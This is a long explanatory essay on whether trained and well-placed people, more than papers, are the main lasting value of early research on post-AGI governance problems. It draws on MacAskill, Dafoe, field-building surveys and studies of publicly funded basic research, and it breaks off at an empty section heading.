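# Training and positioning people as the main lasting product of early work on the AI transition

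## What is the claim that the main product of early work is people?

Some researchers who study how the world should prepare for very advanced AI believe that their most lasting product is trained people. They write papers now about problems that may arrive in five or ten years, such as who may claim minerals on the Moon once robots can mine them. Few people in power may ever read these papers, but the researchers see the main value of a paper as the training its writer gets. The writer spends months learning the subject, and by the time the problem arrives may be advising a minister or running an office in a government agency.

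### AGI, the intelligence explosion and what comes after

The claim depends on a picture of the near future that not everyone shares. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the philosopher William MacAskill described it more simply as "AI that is as good as humans". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), the paper that did most to set out this picture, uses a stricter definition. It counts a system as AGI if it outperforms at least 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

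An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up research, including AI research, so much that decades of progress happen in years. The case for expecting one is mostly arithmetic. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in March 2025 that the computing power available for running AI systems was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that the cost of running a system of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends multiply the number of AI "researchers" the world can run by 25 each year. That hardly matters while AI does only a small share of research. But if AI and human researchers each contributed one unit of effort one year, the next year humans would contribute slightly more than one unit and AI systems 25, so total effort would grow thirteenfold instead of by a few per cent.

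Progress does not increase in proportion to effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect drug development and particle physics, which need slow or expensive experiments, to speed up much less than mathematics or computer science. They still think a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade is likely once AI can stand in for human researchers. They also think an intelligence explosion "may well begin within a decade". MacAskill admits that superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, do not share many of these views.

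To show what such a decade would feel like, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" compresses the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten. The Manhattan Project then starts three months before the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real deliberations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier. Because people in this exercise still read, argue and change their minds at the usual pace while technology speeds up, they have to get through the crisis mostly on what they already knew.

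Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. Post-AGI problems are the other problems that very advanced AI would raise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has a long list of them, and four give the flavour:

- Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse an order or change sides. An army and a police force run by AI systems that obey one person would remove that check.
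- Builders can already make flying drones the size of a bumblebee. One armed, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar.
- Some AI systems may turn out to be digital minds, with experiences or interests that count morally. If they deserve political rights, what rights? One vote for each running copy would hand power to whichever system copied itself fastest.
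- The first country or company to build industry beyond Earth could pull permanently ahead of everyone else without attacking anybody.

The space example may be among the nearest, though it sounds the most remote. In November 2026, *ForeWord*, the newsletter of Forethought, the research group where MacAskill works, published a discussion of how SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could then lock its rivals out of space.

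MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that many problems can wait until we have solved alignment and can ask an aligned superintelligence what to do. Someone who searches for new drugs by hand today, for instance, will soon see AI far outpace the effort. But they think work has to start earlier where a problem arrives before AI can help with it, where the chance to act closes early, or where preparation takes years, as it does for training people. If people remain in charge, their decisions will depend partly on what they already know. Those people will also tend to be whoever held office when things sped up, because terms last for years and finding a replacement can take months.

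### What early work can leave behind

A theory of impact is the series of steps by which a piece of work is supposed to lead to a better outcome. For example, for a paper that argues for a temporary ban on exclusive claims to asteroids to have its intended effect, a diplomat has to read it and put the idea into a draft treaty, other governments have to sign, and the treaty has to hold once mining becomes profitable. Writing out the steps is useful because it forces the author to name who is supposed to act, and when.

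Papers are the most visible product of early research, but it can also produce ready proposals, such as a draft clause or a list of safety tests that an official could adopt at short notice. *Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's literature, distinguishes research that clarifies problems, research that identifies options, and work on concrete policy proposals. Most papers about problems never get as far as a proposal someone could sign. Research can also lead to new institutions. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* suggests founding an institute for space governance, a "CSET for space", named after the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. The institute would work on near-term questions such as data centres in orbit and maintain expertise for later ones.

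Research trains people and can help put them in posts. These are separate results, since a person can know a lot about digital minds but have no access to decision-makers, or hold a powerful job and know nothing about digital minds. Positioning someone means getting them into a role where they can affect a decision, and doing so before the decision comes up. The claim requires both training and positioning. An institute is an awkward case, because much of its value lies in its staff and in the reputation that gets others to listen to them.

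The idea behind the claim is familiar in and around government. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* warns that papers do not guarantee that the right people will act. Its 2025 guide, *The US AI policy landscape*, advises readers to build expertise before their issue becomes urgent, citing COVID-19, when long-time biosecurity specialists quickly became trusted advisers.

### A weak form and a strong form

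The weak form of the claim is that trained people are one useful by-product of early research among several, which hardly anyone would deny. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* comes close to this when it asks for at least some people with deep knowledge of each challenge, who could work out sooner which challenges matter and what to do about them. The request takes up one short paragraph, after pages on AI tools for better decisions, rules for how AI systems should behave, and space treaties. The paper goes a little further on nanotechnology, where expertise is the one thing MacAskill and Moorhouse think worth building early. They expect nanotechnology to arrive so late in an intelligence explosion that preparing for it now has limited value, but they would still like a few people to become experts in it.

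The strong form of the claim is that people are most of the value of early work, so funders should choose and pay for work according to the people it trains. The best-known case for something like it is in *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2020), where the political scientist Allan Dafoe guessed that perhaps 80% of the value of research in his field lay outside the written results.

The two forms lead to different funding decisions when money is short. Suppose a funder has two applications for one grant. An established space lawyer offers to write the best available report on lunar mining rights in three months and will then return to commercial practice. Three recent graduates offer to write weaker reports in six months and will then look for jobs in foreign ministries. A funder who holds the weak form picks the lawyer and treats anything an assistant learns as a bonus, while one who holds the strong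 form picks the graduates. The funder who holds the strong form might also turn down a brilliant project on a subject that no office employs people to handle.

MacAskill's essay *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* supports the weak form of the claim, which is easy to mistake for the strong one. The essay is addressed to the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it ranks people going into neglected post-AGI problems "among the biggest wins" available to that movement's recruiters. It compares this with other uses of recruiters' effort, mainly sending more people into AI safety, but it does not compare people with papers. Someone could agree with all of it and still think the main product is the papers those people write.

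MacAskill's favourite precedent is also awkward for the strong form of the claim. In 2012 and 2013 he attended the seminars for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, found them frustrating and expected little to come of them. He now calls the work enormously influential, and adds that most people do not realise where the ideas come from. In this case the ideas spread without their authors, though the precedent is partly about people too, since MacAskill himself now works on AGI full time.

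### Five conditions

A trained person affects how a problem turns out only if five conditions hold: the person must have learned something useful, stay in the field, hold an influential role at the time, have expertise that applies to the problem as it actually arrives, and change the decision. An imagined career shows how demanding each condition is.

In 2026 Ruth, a 28-year-old lawyer, wins a place on a six-month fellowship in space governance, modelled on one that Forethought has run for three full-time scholars with help from experts in space law. By 2031 AI-run industry has made sites on the Moon valuable far sooner than anyone planned, and American and Chinese negotiators have two weeks to settle whether any country or company may claim exclusive rights to them. The White House needs a position by Friday.

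How useful Ruth is that week depends first on how she spent the fellowship. It would help if she had studied the existing treaties, how quickly machines might build more machines off Earth, and why an early claim could be hard to undo. Six months on the settlement of other galaxies might have led to a better publication but given her nothing she could use in 2031. She also has to know more than an official could learn by asking an AI system, which is hard by then.

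Ruth also has to stay, which is hard in 2027. MacAskill warns in his essay that the newer problems have few organisations able to take people on, and he expects most of those interested to follow other careers for now while planning to switch later. He also puts starting pay in technical AI safety research at some employers at around a million dollars a year, including shares. Nobody is offering Ruth that much, but a satellite company wants a good space lawyer and pays three times what a think tank does. Suppose she takes the think tank job.

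By 2031 Ruth needs a job where she can influence decisions, and bad timing can prevent that even if she does everything right. If she joins the White House as a political appointee in 2027, she may well be out of a job in January 2029, when a new president takes office. A career civil servant keeps the job, but 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* cautions that people who start at a low level usually take a long time to become senior. Her role need not be high-ranking, since decision makers often defer to their staff. With some luck, she joins the State Department in 2029 and two years later runs the small office that drafts the American position.

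The Moon question happens to suit her. The crisis of 2031 could as easily have been about missile interceptors in orbit, which Forethought's November 2026 discussion also covered. A specialist in property claims would then have had little to offer beyond a general feel for how space negotiations go. The value of that general feel depends on transfer, the use of knowledge gained on one problem to do better on a different one. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that forecasts of which problems will arise are poor, and that someone in 1925 who tried hard to foresee the next century would have missed many of its major challenges.

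Suppose Ruth argues for a temporary ban on exclusive claims and the United States adopts it. She has made no difference if the president had already decided on a ban, or if a colleague would have made the same case. Her counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without her. It can be negative, since the ban could turn out to be a mistake. 80,000 Hours says one drawback of government work is a higher risk of accidentally doing harm than in most other AI governance careers.

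This route to a better decision requires all five conditions to hold, so its chance of working is no higher than the chance of the least likely condition. A programme that trains thirty people needs only one person like Ruth, but the thirty do not fail independently. A change of government can remove many of them in one week, and a wrong guess about which problem will arrive can leave the whole group with the wrong expertise. Papers also depend on several conditions, since somebody has to find them, believe them and use them in time. The five conditions therefore do not refute the claim, though it could fail at any of them. The questions that follow test each condition in turn, mostly against cases in which people prepared early for a problem that then came.

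## Why might trained people be worth more than written research?

Allan Dafoe made the fullest case for valuing people over papers in his 2020 essay on AI governance, the study of how people make decisions about AI and which institutions would help them decide well. 80,000 Hours lists him as the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute that also runs fellowships, so he had a stake in the answer. He now works at Google DeepMind.

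### From research to a decision

In Dafoe's asset-decision model, somebody will eventually make an important decision about AI, and earlier research helps if it has left something useful for that decision. The decision-maker might be a chief executive, a general, a diplomat or an activist. Dafoe calls the useful things assets, and they include technical solutions, strategic insights, a shared sense of the risks, competent and well-meaning advisers, and the credibility and connections that get those advisers a hearing. Since papers and people can both be assets, the model does not settle what to fund, and the argument is over which are worth more.

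On the product model, research is valuable mainly for its written answers to specific questions. This suits work on a well-defined problem. Funders paid for COVID-19 vaccine research, for example, because they wanted a vaccine, and anything else the scientists learned was a bonus. Dafoe thinks the model is popular partly because researchers' careers depend heavily on publications, and because an applicant who promises a specific answer can make a better case to a grant committee than one who promises to become wiser.

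On the field-building model, most of the value of research lies in the competence, networks and credibility it creates and the people it helps place in jobs. Dafoe names five such gains, and Ruth, the imagined space lawyer, illustrates each. Her fellowship would bring a lawyer's knowledge into a field that lacks it, make her better at the subject, and give her some intellectual authority, so that officials return her calls. It would also add her to a network that can absorb the next newcomer, and let an institute see how good she is, train her, vouch for her and help her into a job.

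Only some of the five gains come from training. When an institute screens Ruth, it teaches her nothing, and if she would have got the same job anyway, the screening made no difference. A funder who hears that research is valuable because of "people" should ask which of the five gains is meant.

Dafoe gives no data or calculation for his estimate that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lies outside the written product. In a footnote to the figure, he only adds another guess, that the written product accounts for a larger share of the value in technical AI safety, though still less than half. The 80% is one well-informed person's judgement, and another could have said 50%.

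In another footnote, Dafoe says the product model fits better as a governance problem becomes clearer, more urgent and more in need of a written solution. His extreme case is a constitution for an important new institution, though he thinks even its drafters would rely on knowledge they had never written down. So papers should get more of the credit as a problem gets closer. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) listed seven federal AI bills and drafts in November 2026, and papers probably deserve more than 20% of the credit on the questions those cover. Whether digital minds should have a vote is about as far from a written solution as most of AI governance was in 2020, so Dafoe's reasoning still applies there.

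### The plan of 1946

Dafoe doubts the value of papers mainly because he expects plans to become outdated. The right plan for putting AI under international control, for example, depends on which governments are strong, what the danger turns out to be, how leaders perceive it and which parts of AI development anyone can restrict. He predicts that any blueprint drawn up many years ahead is "almost guaranteed to fail". He still thinks people should try to write one, because they learn about the problem by trying, and he quotes Eisenhower's maxim that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. Dafoe says he has learned a great deal about international control that he would struggle to write down but could use in a particular situation.

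Dafoe's example is the attempt to control nuclear weapons after the Second World War. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and Dafoe credits him with helping the physicist Leo Szilard to see early that such weapons would need global control. But events in 1945 and 1946 depended on quarrels between Washington and Moscow over Eastern Europe, espionage, the technical details of making a bomb, the rules of the new United Nations and the quirks of a few powerful men, none of which Wells could have known about.

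The most serious plan was the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, which proposed an international authority to run the dangerous parts of nuclear work. In Dafoe's telling, the report would not have existed without the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, almost derailed it. Then Bernard Baruch, the financier who took the American proposal to the United Nations, distorted it and argued for it badly. The Soviet Union rejected it. Dafoe concludes that a future attempt will need experts on many subjects who can adapt to the problem as it arrives and have trusted access to the people "in the room".

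The story supports him less than he suggests. Bush and Oppenheimer were about as expert and well connected as anyone could be, and they still lost control of the plan once Baruch had it. They met the first four of the five conditions but not the last, which was changing the decision. Wells influenced Szilard without taking part in any of the discussions, which is a point in favour of writing.

Dafoe gives Groves a large share of the blame for wrongly convincing American leaders that the United States would keep its nuclear monopoly for a long time. Groves could do this because he controlled the information about bombs and the world's nuclear supplies. He was knowledgeable, trusted and in a powerful post, but he made American decisions worse. A programme that places people in powerful jobs therefore also needs those people to be right.

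Dafoe thinks the best way to produce trained people may still be for most researchers to concentrate on doing good research. Governments treat basic science in much the same way. Committees award grants on the merits of the research, while governments justify the spending by pointing to the trained people, networks and spin-off companies it produces, a justification that economists have tried to test. A funder who agrees with Dafoe might well turn down three graduates who want to write weak reports on lunar mining, even if they were heading for foreign ministries.

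### The same view in 2025 and 2026

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* asks for a few experts on each challenge to work out which challenges matter, a research task whose result could be a paper, whereas Dafoe wants experts who can act when the decision comes. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point to a possible shortcut in space governance. The field has few experts, so it might be enough to convince them of how drastically AI could change their subject, without training new experts like Ruth.

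GovAI still pursues both aims, though it treats them as separate. In the *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its director, Ben Garfinkel, writes that the institute produces analysis for decision-makers and develops talent to ease the shortage of expertise in their institutions, especially in government. A record 74 people took its three-month fellowship in 2025. That year, alumni of its programmes went on to the US Senate, the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind, among other places.

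People outside this circle have reached similar conclusions. Officials often urge academics to "translate" their findings into simpler language. Meyer's *Troubling translation* (2025) studied two bodies meant to connect researchers with policymakers, including the consortium around the US AI testing centre, and found that simpler language was not enough and that the work depended on building relationships. A Federal News Network commentary, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (October 2026), called for the US government to start rebuilding its own expertise at once.

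Asya Bergal makes the boldest recent version of this argument in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). She works at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, on a team that gave away more than $150 million in 2025 to get more talented people working on catastrophic risks. She argues that if you spend a little time persuading an equally talented friend to devote a career to a problem, you have almost doubled your lifetime impact. She also thinks many new hires at research organisations, including GovAI, would do more good by starting or joining organisations that recruit and train others.

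Bergal's evidence that careers can be steered this way includes a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 60% named, without prompting, at least one programme or organisation that her team funded. Bergal warns that her team found some respondents through those same organisations, that respondents knew who was asking, and that the answers mostly reflect the years 2020 to 2022. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the same survey as evidence that the field would have grown far less without deliberate recruitment. A fifth of the respondents had named 80,000 Hours itself as an influence.

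The survey is decent evidence that programmes change careers, but not that those careers changed any decisions. It also separates people from papers less neatly than the field-building model does, because written work had helped to produce some of the trained people. Eleven per cent of respondents named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early voice on AI risk, and 4 or 5% named the writing of each of MacAskill, Peter Singer, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord.

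### Researchers or advocates?

Some people who share these worries about AI think the field already has too many researchers. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that "we already know enough to act". He says that good safety practices exist but companies don't follow them because nobody forces them to, and that this is because most of the 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs decide AI policy don't think there is a problem. He wants the field to spend far more of its effort talking to those people repeatedly, and he doubts that any of them will read a fifty-page paper. He admits that he has a stake in this argument, since his think tank does this sort of work.

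Segerie cites a ratio of about 3.6 researchers to every advocate in American AI governance. It comes from a 2025 count by the head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, who used organisations' websites and LinkedIn pages to sort people by job title. The total was the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates. The list of names is not public, and many of the classifications were snap judgements. The group's head also had a reason to find a shortage of advocates, since most AI safety donors had refused to fund the group.

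The imbalance remains even after counting the advocacy that researchers do themselves. If every researcher spends a tenth of the week on advocacy and is half as effective per hour as a professional advocate, that adds the equivalent of about ten advocates and removes twenty researchers. This leaves roughly 180 researchers to 65 advocates.

The argument for caring about the ratio is a matter of multiplication. A building crew of a thousand can spare one person to survey the site full time, because the surveyor makes a thousand builders slightly faster. A crew of two cannot. The same goes for research that helps advocates, who in turn help legislators. The head of the Center for AI Policy grades work by its distance from the decision:

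| Steps from the decision | Work |
|---|---|
| 0 | Making and enforcing the rules in government |
| 1 | Persuading those who make them |
| 2 | Drafting specific laws or standards |
| 3 | Commenting on proposals, or suggesting new ones |
| 4 | General theory, overviews and forecasts |

Most AI governance papers sit at three or four steps, so they change nothing unless enough people at every nearer step pick them up.

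This is a good argument against the product model, but it is much weaker against the field-building model. A GovAI fellow who takes a job in a government testing centre works at distance zero, closer to the decision than any advocate. The count leaves out government employees because they are not supposed to push particular policies, so it misses the people field-builders most want to produce. The argument may still apply to fellows who move from one research institute to the next, since they are trained but never get a position close to the decision.

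Segerie, also a field-builder, founded ML4Good, which runs training camps. He reports that about 150 of its roughly 400 alumni now work in AI safety, some of them at the EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute. He also credits a decade of field-building for much of the existence of competent government agencies. He disagrees with Dafoe mostly about what people should learn to do. Dafoe would have Ruth write a good paper, while Segerie would rather she practise explaining one danger to a minister's staff until they believe it.

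His objection is weaker where nobody yet knows what to ask the minister for. He accepts that open questions, such as whether AI systems are sentient, need more research. Many post-AGI problems are still open in this way. But he complains that the AI safety community has started writing about space governance without engaging with the United Nations, which has worked on it for about fifty years.

### Drafts written before the crisis

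In a crisis, officials may use whatever text is already written. *The Pre-Positioning Problem* (2026), the opening post in a series on AI crises, gives three American examples. By its account, the 2008 bank rescue grew out of a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier. The 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks borrowed heavily from recommendations that a commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack was discovered. The PATRIOT Act, passed weeks after the attacks of September 11, drew on surveillance proposals that had previously lacked enough political support. These examples suggest preparing documents in advance. For the same reason, ethanelasky wants an ambitious AI bill drafted now, in case a large enough accident gives Congress the will to pass one.

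These examples don't fit well with Dafoe's prediction about blueprints, but he was talking about plans written many years ahead, and two of the drafts were less than a year old when their crises came. Writing drafts seems worthwhile for problems that could reach a legislature soon, but not for questions like who will own asteroids in the 2030s.

*The Pre-Positioning Problem* attributes the content of crisis laws to trusted people and existing relationships as well as to ready proposals. It notes that in all three cases the legislation came out of relationships inside government. An outsider with an equally good draft would have needed someone inside to put it forward.

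A draft also doesn't settle what happens next. In 2008 the Treasury asked Congress for money to buy bad mortgage assets, but within two weeks of the law's passing it had decided to put the first $250 billion into bank shares instead. ethanelasky describes a smaller case in the current AI bills, where some draft language would let only for-profit organisations become licensed evaluators of AI systems, or would stop evaluators from hiring recent employees of AI companies. Such rules might shut out METR, one of the best-known groups already testing AI systems. Catching a clause like that takes someone who knows the field and sees the draft in time.

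### "It trains people" as an excuse

Almost any project teaches somebody something, so a funder can defend even a paper that is wrong or that nobody reads by saying the writer learned a lot. The head of the Center for AI Policy has heard versions of this argument, including that research brings the movement credibility and useful contacts. He accepts that these benefits are real but thinks they are too small to justify the work when the same person could be lobbying Congress.

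Dafoe argues that the research has to be good for the other benefits to follow. This is partly convincing, because someone who spends a year on a pointless question gains little authority from it and may get into the habit of choosing pointless questions. But it does not explain why research should be the training method. If most of the value is in the people, Dafoe needs to compare a research fellowship with a taught course, a year's placement in a ministry or a junior job with a congressional committee, and he does not.

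In Coefficient Giving's survey, a quarter of respondents named a university group as one of their main influences, and 12% named conferences. Only 3% named the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where GovAI began, and 2% named MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors. Far more students join a campus group than win a research fellowship, and the question was about choosing a career, not becoming good at it. Still, the figures suggest that most people don't enter the field through research. GovAI plans to adapt its talent programmes in 2026 to careers outside research and policy work.

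A funder can make it harder to excuse a weak paper as training by asking, before paying for it, what the writer should be able to do at the end and which employer would want that skill. If the answer is vague, the paper should be worth having for its own sake.

### If AI becomes the expert

AI may overtake the trainees before they become useful. One commenter under Bergal's post guessed that perhaps half the people who take up AI safety in the next year will always be worse at research than frontier AI systems. The commenter expected AI to surpass top experts around 2028, and would already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment.

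Another commenter replied that very little of the field's impact comes through its research, and that most comes from helping people understand what is going on with AI and what might be done. The first commenter agreed that the worry applies much less to policy and communications work, but pointed out that a newcomer who cannot contribute to research has little to offer a mentor, and so loses the usual way into the field. A third reply was that new recruits, including some students, often do useful work in under a year.

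MacAskill and Moorhouse give other reasons to keep human experts. Good AI advice may not reach the people making decisions. In March 2025, for example, civil servants in sensitive posts in Britain and America could not easily use the best publicly available models. Officials may also distrust AI, or follow only the advice they like. They already choose human advisers largely for acquaintance, loyalty and shared ideology, even when they could listen to impartial experts. A minister who ignores an AI system might therefore listen to a human adviser they know.

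Most of these obstacles could shrink as agencies buy secure access and officials get used to new tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse urge governments to speed this up, and if governments do, they will have less need for someone like Ruth to pass on information they could get directly from the AI system.

Suppose that by 2031 AI knows more space law than Ruth does. Her expertise then adds little, and so does the paper she might have written, since anyone in her office can get a better one in minutes. She is still valuable because the secretary of state trusts her and she runs the office that drafts the American position. People could then account for well over Dafoe's 80% of the value, yet the fellowship that trained her would have been worth less than it cost, because she did not need six months of research on lunar mining to earn trust or get a government job. A funder who expects this should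 help promising people go straight into government. The best remaining argument for the fellowship is that Ruth may need it to notice when an AI system, or a colleague quoting one, is wrong.

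## Is training people the main benefit of publicly funded basic research?

Vannevar Bush made the best-known case for spending public money on science in *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945), a report to the US president. He argued that basic research, which scientists do to understand something rather than to make a particular product, eventually brings a country new medicines, industries and weapons. The useful output in this argument is knowledge. *The Impact of Publicly Funded Biomedical and Health Research* (Sampat, 2011) sets out the steps: the government pays for discoveries, companies use them to make their own research more efficient, and the resulting drugs and devices make people healthier.

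Economists later explained why companies would not pay for enough of this research. A company that makes a fundamental discovery can't keep most of the benefit, because its competitors can use the discovery too. Bush also wanted public scholarships and fellowships for young scientists, so he did not think discoveries were all that mattered. But after 1945 governments mostly adopted the argument about knowledge and used it to justify fifty years of growing science budgets. *Assessing the Impact of Basic Research on Society and the Economy* (Martin, 2007) points out that the argument was vague about what form the benefits would take and when they would come.

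### Knowledge that moves with people

Keith Pavitt, an economist at the University of Sussex's Science Policy Research Unit (SPRU), thought this account left out tacit knowledge, the skill, know-how and experience that people bring to a task and have not written down, often because they couldn't. Martin and Tang (2007), in *The benefits from publicly funded research*, list his 1991 article *What makes basic research economically useful?* among the works showing that tacit knowledge matters as much as published results. In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins described how several British laboratories tried to copy a new kind of laser. None managed it from written sources alone, and those that got one working had all learned something essential from people who had already built one. Dafoe's understanding of international control, which he says he would struggle to write down, is knowledge of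 the same kind.

Tacit knowledge spreads when people who have it change jobs or spend time with people who want to learn it. Martin and Tang report many studies in which companies drew heavily on public research done nearby. If published results were all that mattered, a company in Ohio would gain as much from a Californian discovery as a company across the street from the laboratory. Some economists, however, doubt that distance matters so much in itself.

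Published knowledge is also useful only if people can understand it. Economists call a company's ability to find, understand and use outside research its absorptive capacity, and companies generally have to do some research of their own to develop it. Similarly, a ministry with nobody who understands digital minds couldn't make much use of a good paper on them. This makes it hard to divide the value of research between papers and people, as Dafoe did with his 80%. If a paper is useless without a trained reader, and the reader would be much less useful without the paper, nearly all the value could be credited to either one.

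### Seven kinds of benefit

Salter and Martin (2001), in *The economic benefits of publicly funded basic research*, reviewed the statistical studies, surveys and case histories on the subject and sorted the benefits into six kinds. By 2007 Martin and Tang had seven:

1. more useful knowledge, much of it in publications
2. skilled graduates and researchers
3. new instruments and methods, such as the scanning electron microscope
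4. networks through which a company can quickly reach the right expert
5. a greater capacity to solve problems, which companies get partly by hiring people who have done research
6. new companies
7. knowledge about society, such as how the public will react to a new technology

Martin and Tang say that many studies suggest hiring skilled graduates is the most important way companies benefit from basic research. This ranking covers only companies, and they still call new knowledge one of the main channels. An SPRU review reported in Times Higher Education was more cautious, calling graduates "one of the major channels". Salter and Martin concluded that the relative importance of the benefits varies by scientific field, technology and industry, so no simple model is possible.

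Nobody has measured how training ranks against the other benefits of basic research. In his 2007 lecture, Martin called training graduates "arguably the primary form of impact" of academic research and added that its effect was very hard to quantify. Much of the evidence comes from surveys of companies' research managers. These surveys probably overstate the importance of training graduates, because managers know whom they have hired but may not know that a public laboratory invented an instrument they use.

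The best-known numbers are for basic research as a whole. The economist Edwin Mansfield asked managers at American companies how many of their new products and processes had depended on recent academic research. About 10% would have been impossible or significantly delayed without it, and Mansfield estimated the rate of return at 28%. Most other estimates for public research fall between 20 and 50%. Nobody can say how much of these returns came through graduates. Martin complains that the statistical studies mostly treat research as a source of knowledge and ignore its other products.

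Estimates of how much basic research contributed to medical advances vary widely, even when they cover only papers. In 1976 Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps traced the research behind major advances in treating heart and lung disease, and classed 62% of the key articles as basic research. Martin and Tang describe a 2003 re-examination in which researchers judged that method unreliable, used citations to trace five clinical advances instead, and found that between 2% and 21% of the underlying research was basic. Since experts differ this much about papers, which have dates and reference lists, there is little reason to trust a precise figure for the share of the benefits that comes from training people.

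Universities and research funders have also had a financial reason to emphasize people. A finance minister can ask why the country should pay for discoveries that foreigners will publish anyway, and a good answer is that the people it trains may stay and work at home. SPRU wrote the 2000 report *Talent, not Technology* for the body that represented the heads of British universities. The Economics Observatory's *How can public investment in research improve UK economic performance?* reprints a report that Research Councils UK commissioned around 2010, when a new government was promising spending cuts. That report addresses the free-riding question and describes highly trained people as the second core product of universities, alongside new knowledge. This financial incentive doesn't make the argument wrong, but universities and funders would emphasize trained people whether or not they were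 the main benefit.

The note accompanying Salter and Martin's article in the Sussex archive, where Martin deposited it, says the article had a "dramatic impact" on policymakers, who came to think of the benefit of basic research as talent rather than technology. If so, it is somewhat ironic that a paper spread the idea that the benefit is trained people.

Written results have had a bigger success in medicine. American deaths from cardiovascular disease have fallen by about two-thirds since 1950, and a study that Sampat reviews attributes roughly a third of that improvement to changes in behaviour. Research on risk factors contributed by persuading people to smoke less and eat better, which they could do without hiring an epidemiologist. The study estimates a return of 30 to 1 on investments in changing behaviour, against 4 to 1 for treatments. Written results seem to do best when a finding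 can be stated in one sentence and millions of people can act on it. Few conclusions about who should own the Moon are likely to meet both conditions.

### Dismissed professors and bombed laboratories

The closest thing to a direct comparison of the effects of people and papers is a study of American companies listed on the stock market between 1980 and 2015 (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023). It used publications, doctoral dissertations and patents to measure separately the knowledge, trained researchers and inventions that universities produce. The study found that established companies responded to university science only when it reached them as an invention or as a scientist with a doctorate. According to Coughter, who summarised the study for an American organisation that promotes innovation policy, public knowledge alone had a negligible effect.

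This is good evidence for Pavitt's view, at least for large companies. It can't show how governments use research, and a company that responds to a new chemist may be responding to what the chemist has read.

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares how losing scientists and losing buildings affected university research. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities, and after 1938 from Austrian ones. During the war, Allied bombs destroyed university buildings. Neither kind of loss depended on whether a department's research was getting better or worse, so Waldinger could compare departments that lost a lot with departments that lost little.

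A 10% loss of scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while a 10% loss of buildings lowered it by 0.05. If output followed a bell curve, these losses would move a department from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd and 48th percentiles, respectively. The bombed departments recovered, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in the long run. Losing star scientists did by far the most damage, because stars attract other successful scientists.

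The dismissed scientists' papers were still in the library, but their old departments declined anyway. Waldinger measured output mostly by publications, though, so in this study people matter because they produce papers. The dismissed scientists were also already established, many of them eminent, and the study contains no evidence that a training programme could have produced more like them. Many of them carried on working abroad, so the world lost less than Germany did. Equipment matters more now than it did in the 1930s in fields such as particle physics, but this hardly affects research on lunar mining rights, which needs little more than a library and a computer.

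The finding about star scientists raises doubts about a programme that trains thirty people and hopes one of them ends up in the right office. If work on post-AGI problems resembles German physics, the programme might do better to find one outstanding person whom others want to work with. This applies less clearly to Ruth, because a government office needs a competent space lawyer on duty more than a famous one.

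### Doctors who applied to avoid Vietnam

During the Vietnam War, young American doctors faced the draft, and a research post at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, counted as service. Many applied to its Associate Training Programs, which placed doctors in NIH laboratories, usually for two or three years. In *Long-term effects from early exposure to research* (2021), Pierre Azoulay, Wesley Greenblatt and Misty Heggeness studied 3,075 people who applied between 1965 and 1975. They compared participants with applicants who passed the first round of selection but not the last, and adjusted for differences between the two groups' records.

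Participants in the NIH training were twice as likely to choose a research job afterward, and much less likely to give up research for purely clinical work later on. Over their careers they also published more, were cited more and won more grants. Many had learned at NIH to move between laboratory and patient, and they passed this style of research on to younger doctors as they rose to the top of American academic medicine.

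Selection into the programme wasn't random. NIH scientists interviewed the finalists and presumably chose the ones they thought would make the best researchers. They may have noticed a curiosity or drive that the application files didn't record, in which case some of the gap would have appeared without the programme. Azoulay and his co-authors could adjust only for what was in the files. But the draft also brought in doctors who might never have considered research in peacetime, which makes it easier to believe that the programme changed some of them.

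The evidence on the NIH doctors is the best here for anyone who runs a fellowship, because it bears on three of the five conditions. The doctors learned something useful, they stayed in research, and many later held influential positions. But a six-month fellowship in space governance provides much less training, and many medical schools and hospitals wanted to employ the NIH doctors afterward. Their publications and grants are also weak evidence of whether medicine made better decisions because they were in charge.

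### Where grant money sends people

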